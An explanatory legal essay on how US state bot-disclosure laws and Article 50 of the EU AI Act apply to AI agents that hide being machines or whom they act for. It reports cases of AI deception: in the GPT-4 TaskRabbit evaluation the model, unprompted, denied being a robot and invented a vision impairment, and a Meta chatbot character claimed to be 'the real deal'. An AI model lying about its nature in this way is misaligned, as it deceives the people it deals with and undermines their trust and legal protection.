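# How well bot disclosure and anti-impersonation laws constrain deceptive AI agents

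## How an AI agent can deceive people about who it is

Bot-disclosure laws require or reward telling people that they are dealing with a machine. Impersonation laws are much older, and legislators wrote them with human liars in mind. These laws forbid pretending to be another person, or the holder of an office, with a purpose or result that the law condemns, an offence called false personation. Both kinds of law now have to deal with AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal by taking actions, such as sending messages or making purchases, with little human review of each step.

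A chatbot's answer has little effect until somebody acts on it, but an agent can open an account, hire a stranger or negotiate a price itself. This means it deals with people who never chose to use it. In a 2026 client alert, the law firm Baker McKenzie describes this as a shift "from content into conduct", which brings in the law of contract, computer access and civil wrongs (torts) alongside the rules about what a chatbot may output.

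In law, an "agent" is a person who agrees to act on behalf of someone else, the principal, and under the principal's control. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, warn against equating AI agents with legal agents. Software cannot consent to a relationship, and the threat of a lawsuit or prison does not deter it. "Principal" is still a useful word for the person or organisation on whose behalf an AI agent acts. The deployer is the business or body under whose authority the agent runs, and the developer is whoever built the model or the product. One company may fill all of these roles, or several may share them.

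### Five deceptions about identity

The simplest deception is for an agent to hide that it is a machine, without claiming to be anyone in particular. It can let people assume that a human is typing, or deny being software when they ask. In a lawsuit that Baker McKenzie describes, a large online marketplace accused the developer of an AI browser agent of disguising automated activity as ordinary human browsing. A district court ordered the agent to stop, but that order was on hold pending appeal when the firm wrote. The marketplace relied on computer-fraud statutes rather than a bot-disclosure law, and the alleged deception targeted a website more than a person.

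An agent can also pose as a particular real person. Suppose it emails a company's accounts clerk in the name of the finance director and asks for an urgent transfer. The clerk is a victim, and so is the director, whose name the agent used to gain the clerk's trust.

An AI agent can use the authority of a role without impersonating a specific person, for example by posing as the tax office, a bank's security team or a licensed therapist. AI Law Wiki's *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026) reports that Tennessee's governor signed a bill prohibiting AI from representing itself as a mental health professional.

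When an agent invents a persona's name, photograph and life story, there is no impersonated person who could complain. Desai and Riedl imagine a user hostile to the US government who directs an agent to write 200,000 social media posts falsely accusing two politicians. The user tells the agent to make the posts look like the work of many different people and to release them over two weeks so that public support seems to grow. One fake persona would hardly matter, but together they mislead readers about how many people hold the opinion.

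The fifth deception is concealing the principal, the party the agent acts for, which an agent can do even while admitting that it is a machine. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) calls this the disclosure problem. Its example is a bot that books restaurant tables so that its owner can resell them. The restaurant believes a diner has booked, but it is holding the table for a reseller it cannot identify, and it may have nobody to pursue if no one turns up.

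A human agent who makes a contract without naming the principal becomes a party to it. This applies whether the principal is "unidentified" (the other side knows that the agent represents someone, but not whom) or "undisclosed" (the other side doesn't know that a principal exists). The other side can then sue the agent, which gives the agent a good reason to name the principal. This fallback isn't available when the agent is software. A restaurant, for example, cannot collect a debt from a program, so it would have to look for the developer, if it could work out who that was.

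Riedl and Desai think this gap is narrower in ordinary online shopping, where the seller requires a card or bank account before handing over the goods. That check supplies most of the identification the seller needs. The danger lies in dealings that happen before such a check or without one, where an agent can negotiate and make promises for a principal who later backs out. Riedl and Desai want developers to train agents to disclose their principals as part of general honesty training, which so far has not covered this.

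### GPT-4 and the hired worker

The best-known early example comes from the testing of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Today's agents are far more capable, but few later cases have such a full public transcript. The example also shows how several of these deceptions can fit into one short conversation.

OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC) access to early versions of GPT-4 to find out whether the model could copy itself and gather resources on its own. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. Prompted to reason out loud, the model wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it was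 not a robot and had a vision impairment.

ARC Evals' transcript, *The TaskRabbit example*, shows how much of the episode the evaluators had arranged. In the prompt, they told the model that it could not solve CAPTCHAs and that its task was to hire a human to open an account with a paid CAPTCHA-solving service. They also gave it a TaskRabbit login, a debit card with $250 on it and a fake name, Mary Brown. A researcher acted as the web browser, carrying out the model's typed commands by hand and describing the screen to it. When the new account's login page presented a CAPTCHA, the model proposed passing the puzzle to another copy of itself. The researcher deleted that step and added a hint that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. The worker solved one, and asked whether the client was a robot only after a second appeared.

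The published prompt contains no instruction to deny being a machine, although ARC Evals redacted some of the wording. The model made up the vision impairment itself. The worker sent the answer and received a five-star review and a 10% tip. By then the CAPTCHA had expired, and the researcher ended the run.

This was one exchange with one worker, in a run that a researcher had to rescue, so it is limited evidence of what the model could do in general. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) acknowledges the heavy human scaffolding but still concludes that the model was fully capable of getting humans to do things for it by fitting its deception to the situation. ARC itself found that the versions it tested were ineffective at replicating on their own.

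Lawyers will be interested in which lies came from humans and which from the model. The conversation hid the fact that the speaker was a machine, that its persona was invented and that a research organisation was behind it. Humans had chosen the name Mary Brown. The model produced the denial and the excuse, which no human had asked for or, it seems, expected. The incidents of 2026 also involved lies from both humans and models, but humans contributed much less.

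### Why the law must find a human or a company

An AI agent is not a legal person, so unlike a company, it cannot own property, sign contracts or appear in court under its own name. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, explains that nobody can sue or prosecute an AI system, so somebody has to find a person or company to hold accountable for it. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert panel, started from the same premise in its legal statement of 7 July 2026. The law firm Freshfields reports that the panel thought existing English private law could generally deal with harms from AI without a new liability regime.

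Several American states have written this point into law. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists laws in Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024), and further bills in at least six states. Oklahoma's House of Representatives voted 94 to 2 for a bill whose sponsor wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI". Tony Rost, who wrote the article, objects that these laws permanently settle a scientific question about AI consciousness, with no date for review. Rost agrees that companies should remain liable, but thinks a law with an expiry date would ensure this just as well.

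The opposite approach would be to make the agent a legal person, liable for its own actions. The European Parliament raised this idea for robots in 2017, but it went no further. The Law Commission sees some appeal in it because it could fill gaps where no human is at fault. But developers might use the agent to avoid liability themselves, and someone who won a case against an agent could collect nothing unless the agent had its own money.

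Companies have already tried to avoid liability for what their software tells people. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly led a customer to expect a discount. The airline argued before a Canadian tribunal that it was not liable for information from one of its "agents, servants, or representatives", and the tribunal rejected the argument in 2024, as Desai and Riedl recount. The chatbot had made a mistake about a fare, not lied about its identity, but a deployer whose agent lied about being human might try the same defence. In 2025 California barred one form of this defence. When a plaintiff alleges harm from AI, a defendant who developed, modified or used the system may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. According to Baker McKenzie, the defendant may still dispute causation and foreseeability. The plaintiff must still prove the rest of the case.

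### The legal vocabulary

A prosecutor or plaintiff must prove every part, or element, of a case. For most crimes, one element is a state of mind, known as *mens rea*. A person whose agent poses as a bank when writing to the bank's customers acts with intent (some American codes say "purpose") if their aim is to fool the customers, and with knowledge if they are aware that the agent is doing it, whatever their aim. They are reckless if they are aware of a risk that the agent will do it and unreasonably take that risk. Negligence is a lower standard, met when the person fails to notice or guard against a risk that a reasonable person would have dealt with. Strict liability requires no particular state of mind, only that the forbidden thing happened.

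The Law Commission gives an example of how much can depend on this one element. A British statute makes it a crime to knowingly or recklessly make a false statement to persuade someone to enter certain financial agreements. Suppose a company lets an AI system handle all its messages to investors, and the system learns that false statements attract more investors. If no employee reads the messages, it is hard to prove that the company knew the statements were false. To prove recklessness, the prosecutor would have to show that the company knew the system might send false statements and unreasonably took that risk, which depends on how people built, tested and deployed the system. Because a company has no mind of its own, the prosecutor also generally has to find a person whose state of mind the law will treat as the company's. If the prosecutor can establish neither knowledge nor recklessness,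 nobody can be convicted of the crime, even though investors lost money because of false statements.

Enforcement takes three main routes:

- In a criminal case the state prosecutes, must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and can ask for a fine or imprisonment.
- In a civil case one party sues another, usually for compensation (damages) or for an order to stop (an injunction), and need only show that its account is more likely true than not.
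- In regulatory enforcement a public authority, such as a consumer-protection agency, investigates and then orders changes or seeks money, sometimes through a court and sometimes by its own decision.

A civil penalty is money that an authority collects without a criminal conviction. It punishes and deters, and it need not match anyone's loss. Statutes often set the amount per violation, so how violations are counted matters when one program can send the same message all day.

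A private right of action lets an injured person sue under a statute. If a bot-disclosure law lacks one, a deceived customer's only recourse under that law is to complain to the authorities and hope they act.

Vicarious liability makes one person liable for another's wrong, usually an employer for an employee's. Under the American rules in Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, an employer is liable for torts that employees commit within the scope of their work, even if the employer was not at fault. The doctrine applies awkwardly to AI agents because it assumes an employee who committed a wrong, and an AI agent is neither an employee nor legally capable of committing a wrong. A court can often still hold the deployer liable by treating the agent as the deployer's instrument and its message as the deployer's own.

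### The order of the questions

Anyone who wants to hold somebody to account for an agent's deception has to answer a series of questions, and the Mary Brown exchange can serve as an example. The first question is which rule applies. A bot-disclosure law might, such as California's BOT Act of 2018 or Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. So might the law of false personation, fraud or unfair business practices. The answer depends on which of the five deceptions took place and what the agent was trying to obtain.

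If the rule requires intent, it is also unclear whose intent counts, because the researchers chose the false name but the model produced the denial. At least two parties could be held responsible, the organisation that ran the test and the company that built the model. When a stranger runs an agent from a rented server, investigators may not find anyone to hold responsible.

ARC's model sent one false denial to one worker, who was paid and tipped. A business could have an agent send the same denial to ten thousand people. To set the penalty, a court would need to decide whether the business committed one violation or ten thousand.

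It is also unclear whether disclosure would have changed the outcome. The worker suspected a robot, joked about it and carried on after a one-line excuse. An honest answer might have ended the job, or the worker might have taken the money anyway. Legislators need some idea of which is more likely before they rely on disclosure as the remedy. They also have to work out how to word a duty so that it binds a person who neither wrote the lie nor read it.

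## Whether a US state bot-disclosure law applies

When an agent has hidden that it is a machine, a bot-disclosure law is the natural place to start, because it addresses that deception directly and applies even if no one was impersonated. In the United States, these laws come mainly from the states, and they differ greatly in when they apply. California's depends on what the person using the bot intended, Maine's on what a reasonable consumer might believe, and Utah's mostly on whether anyone asked if they were dealing with a machine.

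### The elements of California's BOT Act

California was the first US jurisdiction to pass a bot law, according to *I Smell a Bot*, a comment in the Houston Law Review. The governor signed the BOT Act, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), on 28 September 2018, and it took effect on 1 July 2019. Its author, Senator Robert Hertzberg, was mainly worried about fake accounts on social media. *SB 1001* (2018), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an early draft, drew on a New York Times investigation of Devumi, a company that had at least 3.5 million automated accounts and sold them many times over as followers for celebrities, businesses and politicians. The early draft would have banned the use of any undisclosed bot with "the intention of misleading", whatever its user hoped to gain.

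The final ban, in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, is much narrower. It applies to a person who uses a bot online to communicate or interact with someone in California, and who:

- intends to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity;
- does so for the purpose of "knowingly deceiving the person about the content of the communication"; and
- wants to bring about a purchase or sale of goods or services, or to influence a vote in an election.

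A person who discloses the bot is not liable under the section.

**What counts as a bot.** California's *Business and Professions Code section 17940* defines a bot as an automated online account whose actions or posts are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person". It makes more sense to judge this by who produced the individual posts than by who set the account running. The second test might exclude every AI agent, since a person told the agent what to do, but it would also exclude ordinary spam bots and leave the law covering almost nothing. *I Smell a Bot* adds that the definition allows some direct human control, so a user can't escape it by typing the occasional message.

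The law is harder to apply to an agent that works through its user's own account, because the definition of a bot counts the actions of the whole account rather than those in one conversation. Suppose someone has used a marketplace account for years and lets an agent take over the chat for one sale. The user could argue that the account is not a bot because a person produced most of its history. A prosecutor would reply that only the disputed messages matter, but the text does not limit the count to them.

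California's Act covers only bots that communicate "online", which means on a public-facing website, web application or digital application, including a social network. A marketplace chat clearly counts. Email is less certain, and an ordinary telephone call seems to fall outside the definition. The person the bot communicates with must be in California, but the bot's user can be anywhere. The law firm Perkins Coie notes that it is often hard or impossible to know where the other party is, so a cautious business has a reason to disclose to everyone. The Act defines "person" to include companies and public bodies, so the ban also protects a company whose purchasing staff chat with a bot.

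The Act's most demanding requirement is intent. The person using the bot must want people to mistake it for a human and also want to deceive them about what it tells them. In the GPT-4 test run, the model's denial that it was a robot concerned its identity, and the vision impairment it invented concerned the content. A prosecutor would have to show that a person had both aims, because the Act makes the person using the bot liable.

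The Act's ban probably doesn't cover a person whose bot tells the truth about everything except being a bot. A prosecutor could argue that the speaker's identity is part of the content, so that posing as human meets both the identity and content requirements. But the Act already requires an intent to mislead about identity, so this reading would make the words about content redundant, and courts generally avoid readings that do that.

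The Act covers only bots used to influence a sale or a vote. Desai and Riedl's imagined campaign of 200,000 posts accusing two politicians would qualify if the user wanted to influence votes, but not if the user only wanted to spread distrust between elections. The Act also leaves out bots used to seek personal information, friendship or more followers. Much of Devumi's business, which helped to motivate the bill, would be difficult to prosecute under the final Act unless someone could tie a fake account to a particular sale or vote.

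The BOT Act does not require disclosure in every conversation, but it stops applying once the person using the bot gives a clear, conspicuous notice reasonably designed to inform people that they are dealing with a bot. This is true even if the bot later lies about the goods. The victim would then have to rely on other law, such as fraud, which the Act leaves in place.

The law is less clear when a bot contradicts its own label. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410* (2025) quotes a test by WIRED magazine of Max, a Meta chatbot character modelled on the chef Roy Choi. Chats with such characters carried the label "AI by Meta" under the avatar, but when WIRED asked Max whether it was an AI, it replied, "I'm the real deal, baby!" If a character like this were selling something, its operator would point to the label. A prosecutor could answer that a notice is not reasonably designed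 to inform people if the bot then denies it. Either side could win, because the BOT Act has no separate rule that a bot must answer truthfully when someone asks.

### The threshold of 10 million visitors

The Act's ban covers bots on websites of any size, even one with two hundred visitors a month, though summaries of the Act disagree about this. The ban uses the word "online", which has no minimum size. One online compliance guide, *California Bot Disclosure Law (SB 1001)*, limits the duty to bots on platforms with at least 10 million monthly US users, but that number comes from the definition of "online platform". Outside the definitions, that term appears only in section 17942(c), which confirms that the Act places no duty on the service providers of such platforms, including web hosts and internet providers.

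The Act's visitor threshold comes from an early draft that imposed duties on platforms with at least 50 million monthly US visitors. Those platforms would have had to let users report suspected bots, investigate each report within 72 hours and send regular reports to the Attorney General. The Legislature later dropped these duties and lowered the threshold to 10 million, but it left the definition of a platform in the Act, where it now has very little effect.

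### Who can enforce the BOT Act

The BOT Act does not name an enforcer or set a penalty. *People v. Robots* (Stricke, 2020) identifies this as the main criticism of the Act and proposes enforcing it through the tort of fraudulent deceit and California's Unfair Competition Law. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice". Because "unlawful" includes breaches of other statutes, a prosecutor can base a case on a BOT Act violation. *No Bots About It*, by the law firm Steptoe, also points to "fraudulent" as a possible basis.

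The Attorney General, district attorneys and certain county and city lawyers can sue under the Unfair Competition Law. They can ask a court to stop the practice and order the return of money or property to the people who lost it. The Attorney General can also seek up to $2,500 per violation, according to Perkins Coie. A private plaintiff can sue only if they suffered an injury and lost money or property because of the practice, as the Senate committee explained in 2018.

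That condition rules out many of the people a bot might deceive. A customer who unknowingly dealt with a bot but paid a fair price for goods that matched their description has lost nothing. A voter misled by a bot has not lost money either, so only government lawyers could act. Even they would have to show a business act or practice, which may be difficult if a volunteer ran the bot for a political cause. Stricke expects claims to do best in commercial cases, though he thinks a wilful attempt to undermine an election might also be worth pursuing.

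California's AB 410 bill would have dropped the intent requirements and added its own penalties (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 410*, 2025), but it stalled in committee in August 2025 (California Legislature, *AB410*).

### How later laws avoid the problem of intent

New Jersey's legislators started from California's wording but removed the phrases about misleading people and knowingly deceiving them, which are the hardest part to prove. The New Jersey Legislature's *A4563* shows these phrases struck out in brackets. The law as passed, the New Jersey Legislature's *An Act concerning the use of bots under certain circumstances* (2019), requires disclosure at the start of any bot conversation connected with selling or advertising merchandise or real estate. It also applies to bots that seek support for a candidate, a party or a ballot question. *New Jersey*,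 by the law firm Orrick, dates the law to 19 July 2020.

New Jersey also changed the definition of a bot to cover accounts whose posts are not "directly generated by a live natural person". An AI agent's messages clearly meet this test even when a person gave the agent its goal, so a defendant cannot argue that they are really "the result of a person". Penalties are $2,500 for a first offence, $5,000 for a second and $10,000 for each later one. The Attorney General can also ask for an injunction, but the text gives a deceived buyer no right to sue.

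The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot to engage in trade* (2025) prohibits using a chatbot, or any other computer technology, to trade with a consumer in a way that "may mislead or deceive a reasonable consumer" into thinking it is human, unless the consumer is given a clear and conspicuous notice. A violation does not require that the business intended to deceive or that the particular consumer was fooled. A fluent agent with a first name and a sense of humour would probably need a notice, but a crude menu of buttons would not. Orrick dates the law to 24 September 2025. A violation counts as a breach of Maine's Unfair Trade Practices Act and is enforced under that Act.

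In Utah, a business often doesn't have to disclose that it is using AI until somebody asks. The Utah Legislature's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies to systems that simulate conversation and produce unscripted output "with limited or no human oversight", which describes AI agents well. A supplier using such a system in a consumer transaction must disclose it when a person makes a "clear and unambiguous request" to know whether they are dealing with AI. Companies could dispute whether a request was clear enough. If a customer asked as lightly as the TaskRabbit worker did, the company might claim that it took the question for a joke.

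Utah has a stricter rule for people who provide services in licensed or state-certified occupations. They must disclose generative AI before a written exchange, or at the start of a spoken one, if the interaction is high-risk. High-risk interactions include collecting health, financial or biometric data, and giving personal advice that someone might rely on for a significant decision. Davis Polk's *Utah scales back reach of generative AI consumer protection law* explains that the original law required disclosure at the start of any consumer interaction in a regulated occupation, until amendments narrowed it in 2025. A separate Utah statute, the Utah Legislature's *Disclosure requirements* (2025), requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI before first use, after seven days without use and whenever the user asks.

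Utah's law also exempts a business from enforcement of the disclosure rules if its system identifies itself as AI at the outset and throughout the conversation, which gives the business a reason to disclose before anyone asks. When Utah's Division of Consumer Protection brings a case under any statute it enforces, the defendant cannot raise the defense that generative AI made the statement or carried out the act. This rules out the argument Air Canada tried with its chatbot.

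The largest group of recent laws covers companion chatbots, mostly products that show human-like traits and keep up a relationship with the user over time. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) dates New York's law to 5 November 2025 and California's, SB 243, to 1 January 2026. Both require operators to tell users that they are not talking to a human. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that twelve states had passed such laws by 1 September 2026. Those in New York, California and Hawaii were in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Washington's goes furthest on identity, because it will require providers to stop their chatbots from expressly telling any user that they are human.

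These laws will seldom help a stranger whom an agent has contacted, because they protect the product's own users, who at least know which app they opened. All but Hawaii's also have exceptions for chatbots used for business purposes. These exceptions matter most in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska, where the basic definition covers any bot that simulates human conversation. A business agent that negotiates with suppliers would meet the definition there but would probably fall within the exception.

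| Law | What triggers it | Mental element | Who owes the duty | Who enforces it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California BOT Act | An undisclosed bot used online to win a sale or influence a vote | Intent to mislead about identity, for the purpose of knowingly deceiving about content | The person using the bot | Public lawyers, or a private plaintiff who lost money or property, through the Unfair Competition Law | Up to $2,500 per violation in a case by the Attorney General |
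| New Jersey bot law | An undisclosed online bot used in selling, advertising or seeking political support | None | The person using the bot | The state, in a civil action; the Attorney General for injunctions | $2,500, then $5,000, then $10,000 |
| Maine chatbot law | Trade with a consumer in a way that may make a reasonable consumer think the system is human | None | The person using the technology in trade | As the Unfair Trade Practices Act provides | As the Unfair Trade Practices Act provides |
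| Utah, consumer transactions | A clear question about whether AI is in use | None | The supplier | Division of Consumer Protection | Up to $2,500 per violation; up to $5,000 for defying an order |
| Utah, regulated occupations | A high-risk interaction with generative AI | None | The individual providing the service | Division of Consumer Protection | Same as for consumer transactions |
| Companion-chatbot laws | A user's conversation with a companion product | None in the basic duty to disclose | The operator or provider | Varies by state; users can sue in Oregon and Washington | Varies; $1,000 per violation in Oregon |

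### Selling a used car by chat

Suppose a woman opens an online marketplace account for her AI agent and tells it to sell her old hatchback. The agent gives the correct mileage, mentions a repaired bumper and asks a fair price. When a buyer asks about a viewing, the agent replies, "Saturday's good, I'm around after ten." The buyer assumes a person is typing and never asks. The owner guessed this would happen and was happy to let it, because she thinks people haggle harder with machines.

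If the buyer is in California, the BOT Act probably does not apply, because everything the agent said about the car was true and so the owner was not trying to deceive the buyer about the content of the messages. The word "I" in the message about Saturday doesn't change this, as long as someone will be there to show the car. The Act's other conditions are easier to meet. The account is a bot, the chat is online, the owner wants to make a sale, and she may have intended to mislead the buyer about the agent's identity.

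If the buyer is in New Jersey, the owner has broken the law. A car is merchandise in the ordinary sense, she used an online bot in connection with its sale, and the agent did not identify itself at the outset. Her honesty about the bumper is irrelevant. The statute applies to natural persons as well as companies, so it does not obviously matter that she is selling only one car. She faces a civil penalty of $2,500 for a first offence, which might be a large share of the car's value.

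In Maine, the message about Saturday could easily lead a reasonable consumer to think a human wrote it. It is doubtful whether a private sale of one car counts as "trade and commerce", a term the chatbot law borrows from the Unfair Trade Practices Act. A dealer who used the same agent would find it much harder to argue that the sale falls outside that term.

Utah's law would not require the owner to disclose that the buyer is talking to an AI, because the buyer didn't ask. If the buyer had written, "Am I talking to a real person or an AI?", a supplier would have had to answer truthfully. Whether the owner is a supplier depends on a definition in Utah's general consumer-sales law. If that definition covers only people who sell regularly, she could ignore the question without breaking the disclosure rule, though a dealer would have to answer it. The companion-chatbot laws of New York and California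 would not help the buyer in any of these cases, because the agent is a sales tool rather than a companion.

Now suppose the owner knows the car was in a serious crash but tells the agent to say it has never been in an accident, and the agent does. The BOT Act then applies, because she wanted the buyer to believe both that a human was writing and that the car was undamaged. A buyer who overpaid has also lost money, which makes the requirement for a private claim easier to meet. But the BOT Act would not cover the same lie if the agent had opened with "I'm an automated assistant" in clear type.

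The lie does not affect whether the owner broke New Jersey's or Maine's disclosure rule, although it may violate other laws. In Utah, the lie does not create a duty to disclose, but a dealer facing a case under the state's consumer-protection statutes could not defend itself by blaming the AI for the statement.

If the agent invented the clean accident history without the owner's knowledge, the case under the BOT Act is much weaker. The owner may have wanted the buyer to think the agent was human, but she did not knowingly deceive anyone about the crash. This isn't a problem under New Jersey's law, which only requires proof that she used a bot without disclosing it.

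Finally, suppose the agent tells the truth but makes the sale by telephone, in a convincing human voice. California's and New Jersey's bot laws apply only to online conversations, so they appear not to cover an ordinary call, though they might cover a voice call inside the marketplace's app. Maine's definition of a chatbot includes "aural communications", and Utah's definition of generative AI includes audio, so their rules apply to the call as they did to the chat.

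California has an older rule for automated calls, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarises in its analysis of AB 410. A live human voice must introduce the call, ask whether the person agrees to hear a prerecorded message, and tell them if the message uses an artificial voice. This would give the buyer more warning than the BOT Act does, but the rule may not apply to an agent that generates its replies during the call, because those replies are not prerecorded.

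### The enforcement record

Three general web searches on 6 December 2026 found no action or judgment under the BOT Act. One combined "17941" with "lawsuit" or "judgment", another combined "Bus. & Prof. Code § 17941" with "motion to dismiss", and the third was for enforcement of the Act since 2019. The searches did not include court databases, so they may have missed complaints or settlements that got no attention online. They also did not cover enforcement in Utah, Maine, New York or New Jersey.

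The California Senate Judiciary Committee's 2025 analysis fits this result. It describes the BOT Act and why the state might need a stronger law, but mentions no cases under the existing one.

An absence of cases could mean that businesses are complying. The Assembly committee reported in 2025 that the industry standard was for language models and customer-service bots to be open about being artificial. But the Act's design would explain the absence equally well. A prosecutor who can prove that a seller knowingly deceived customers about a product can usually bring an ordinary fraud or false-advertising case. Adding a BOT Act claim means also proving that the seller used a bot and meant to hide it, for little apparent gain. The Act would be more useful where the seller deceived customers only about the bot's identity, but it probably does not apply in those cases.

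Prosecutors in New Jersey and Maine have a simpler case to prove, but they still have to find out that an undisclosed bot was involved, and a satisfied customer has no reason to complain. By December 2026, Maine's law had been in force for just over a year, and nine of the twelve companion-chatbot laws had not yet taken effect. Courts had probably issued few decisions interpreting these laws.

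## Whether the European Union's disclosure duty applies

Most of the American laws bind whoever uses the bot. Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act instead binds the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The provider must design the system so that people learn they are interacting with AI.

The disclosure duty governs how a product is built, so a provider can breach it regardless of its state of mind. Releasing an agent that doesn't identify itself is a breach whether the provider meant to fool people or forgot to include the disclosure, and whether the agent sells something, seeks votes or makes small talk. The provider's state of mind matters only when an authority sets the fine and considers whether the breach was negligent or deliberate.

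The fullest explanation of the article is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, about two weeks before the duty took effect. A provider outside the EU must comply if people in the EU use its system's output, although incidental or unforeseeable use is not enough on its own. Older products got no extra time, so a chatbot released in 2024 had to comply from 2 August 2026.

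The duty is less clear when a provider builds an agent to disclose that it is an AI and the agent lies anyway. The provider could argue that the article concerns design, and that one false denial in a million conversations doesn't make a design defective. The European Commission takes a stricter view and expects providers to keep people "effectively and consistently informed" throughout the system's life, whoever deploys it. On that reading, a provider that learned its agent sometimes claims to be human would have to fix the agent, even though nobody at the company intended it to lie.

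### The four scope tests

Article 50(1) covers an agent if it is an AI system intended to interact directly with natural persons. The Act does not define "AI agent", but the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that an agent will typically count as an AI system. An out-of-office reply or a menu of fixed answers will not count as one.

Interaction means a two-way exchange, in which the person can send something and the system can respond. One message and one reply are enough, and the AI can start the exchange. An agent that emails a stranger and can read the answer therefore meets this definition, while a spam filter does not.

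The AI must also interact with the person directly. If a customer-service worker uses AI to draft replies but checks and sends them herself, the customer is dealing with her, not the AI. The European Commission warns that the mere possibility of a human stepping in does not remove the duty. Someone has to review the messages properly and act as the customer's main contact, so an employee who approves drafts without reading them would presumably not count.

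"Natural persons" includes people at work, such as a purchasing clerk who negotiates for a company. The article doesn't cover two agents that settle invoices between themselves, as long as their messages aren't meant to reach a human.

### The exception for obvious cases

A provider can leave out the notice if a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person would find it obvious that they are interacting with AI. This resembles Maine's reasonable-consumer test but has the opposite default, because a provider in the EU must give notice unless it can show that such a person would have almost no doubt.

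The European Commission accepts that the exception covers a coding assistant available only to professional developers, and characters in a single-player video game. It rejects the exception for helpdesk chatbots and for robotic pets that look and behave like real animals. It points out that people may know chatbots exist without recognising the one they are talking to. The provider must also consider children, elderly people and others who might find it less obvious that they are dealing with an AI. An agent that writes to strangers in fluent prose will almost never qualify, because its provider cannot know who will read the message.

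### What paragraph 31 expects of agents

Paragraph 31 of the guidelines, which is written for agents, covers any agent that can interact with the person instructing it or with anyone else it meets while carrying out a task, such as making a booking, handling correspondence, negotiating a contract or buying something. The European Commission expects providers to build such an agent so that it discloses that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting.

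A provider often can't predict whom an agent will contact. A customer might use the same agent to sort files and to negotiate with a plumber. In that case, the provider must design and instruct the agent to identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to interact with a human. The agent should also remind its own user that it is an AI at key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation or relies on another AI system's output.

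The duty to name the principal would address Riedl and Desai's example of a bot that books restaurant tables for a reseller. Under paragraph 31, the agent would have to disclose both that it is a bot and whom it was booking for. But the provider doesn't know this name when it builds the agent, so the agent would have to get it from the user, and a reseller could enter a false one. The guidelines mention verifiable digital credentials as a way for agents to identify themselves but don't require them.

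This half of paragraph 31 also has a weak basis in the Act. Article 50(1) requires only that people learn they are interacting with an AI system and does not mention a principal. The Commission says the addition is needed to show who delegated authority to the agent and who is accountable for the consequences. A provider fined only for omitting the principal's name would have a good argument that the Commission had added a duty the legislature never passed.

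The Act never uses the word "agent", and the Commission considered adding rules on agents through the 2026 amendments but decided not to. A draft of the guidelines nevertheless required agents to disclose wherever contact with a human was plausible, even if it wasn't certain. Conventus Law, commenting on the draft, called this "a meaningful expansion".

### Notices that do not count

The European Commission leaves the form of the notice to the provider, but considers several common forms insufficient on their own:

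- a line in the terms and conditions, a web address or the documentation;
- a watermark or metadata that only software can read;
- a vague word such as "assistant", or a human-like presentation that may mislead people;
- a general statement such as "Services on this website use AI";
- a technical description such as "this system uses LLMs".

AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, takes the same view. Its *Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals* lists "I am a digital assistant" among the inadequate notices. Products already on sale elsewhere could fall short of this standard. Digitalisierung & Recht's *KI-Agenten und KI-Verordnung*, a November 2026 post on a German law firm's blog, describes xAI's Grok Bot, which has been able to phone people for its users in the United States since 4 November. The terms of use make the user solely responsible for the call and require the agent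 to introduce itself as a virtual assistant acting for the customer. In the EU, that introduction might be inadequate both because "assistant" is ambiguous and because "the customer" could be anyone.

One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough. The European Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, including financial, legal and health advice, complaints handling and conversations with AI companions. Providers must also make sure that the system discloses that it is an AI whenever someone asks or the conversation suggests that they are confused about this.

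The guidelines go further than Utah's rule for consumer transactions, which depends on a clear request. Under the guidelines, the TaskRabbit worker's half-joking question would be enough, and the provider would have had to prevent GPT-4's denial. A label at the start also does not excuse a false answer later, a point that California's BOT Act leaves open.

The result would also change for the hatchback sale if the buyer were in France. The agent would have to identify itself as an AI before discussing the bumper, and the company that supplied it would be responsible if it didn't. Article 50(1) would not require the owner to tell the buyer, even if she had hoped the agent would pass for human.

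### Who escapes the duty

That result follows from the largest gap in Article 50, which places the duty to tell people they are talking to an AI on providers alone. Deployers have other duties under the article, mainly to label deepfakes. Suppose a travel company buys an agent that introduces itself as AI, then instructs it to drop the introduction and call itself Sophie. The provider could argue that it supplied a compliant product, and the travel company could argue that the duty doesn't apply to it because it is only a deployer.

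An authority could tell the provider that a properly designed agent would refuse such an instruction, or it could treat the travel company as the provider of a new system. The European Commission says a company becomes the provider of a new system when it modifies an existing one, for instance with new training data, and puts it into service under its own name. Whether a few lines of instructions count as a modification is an open question.

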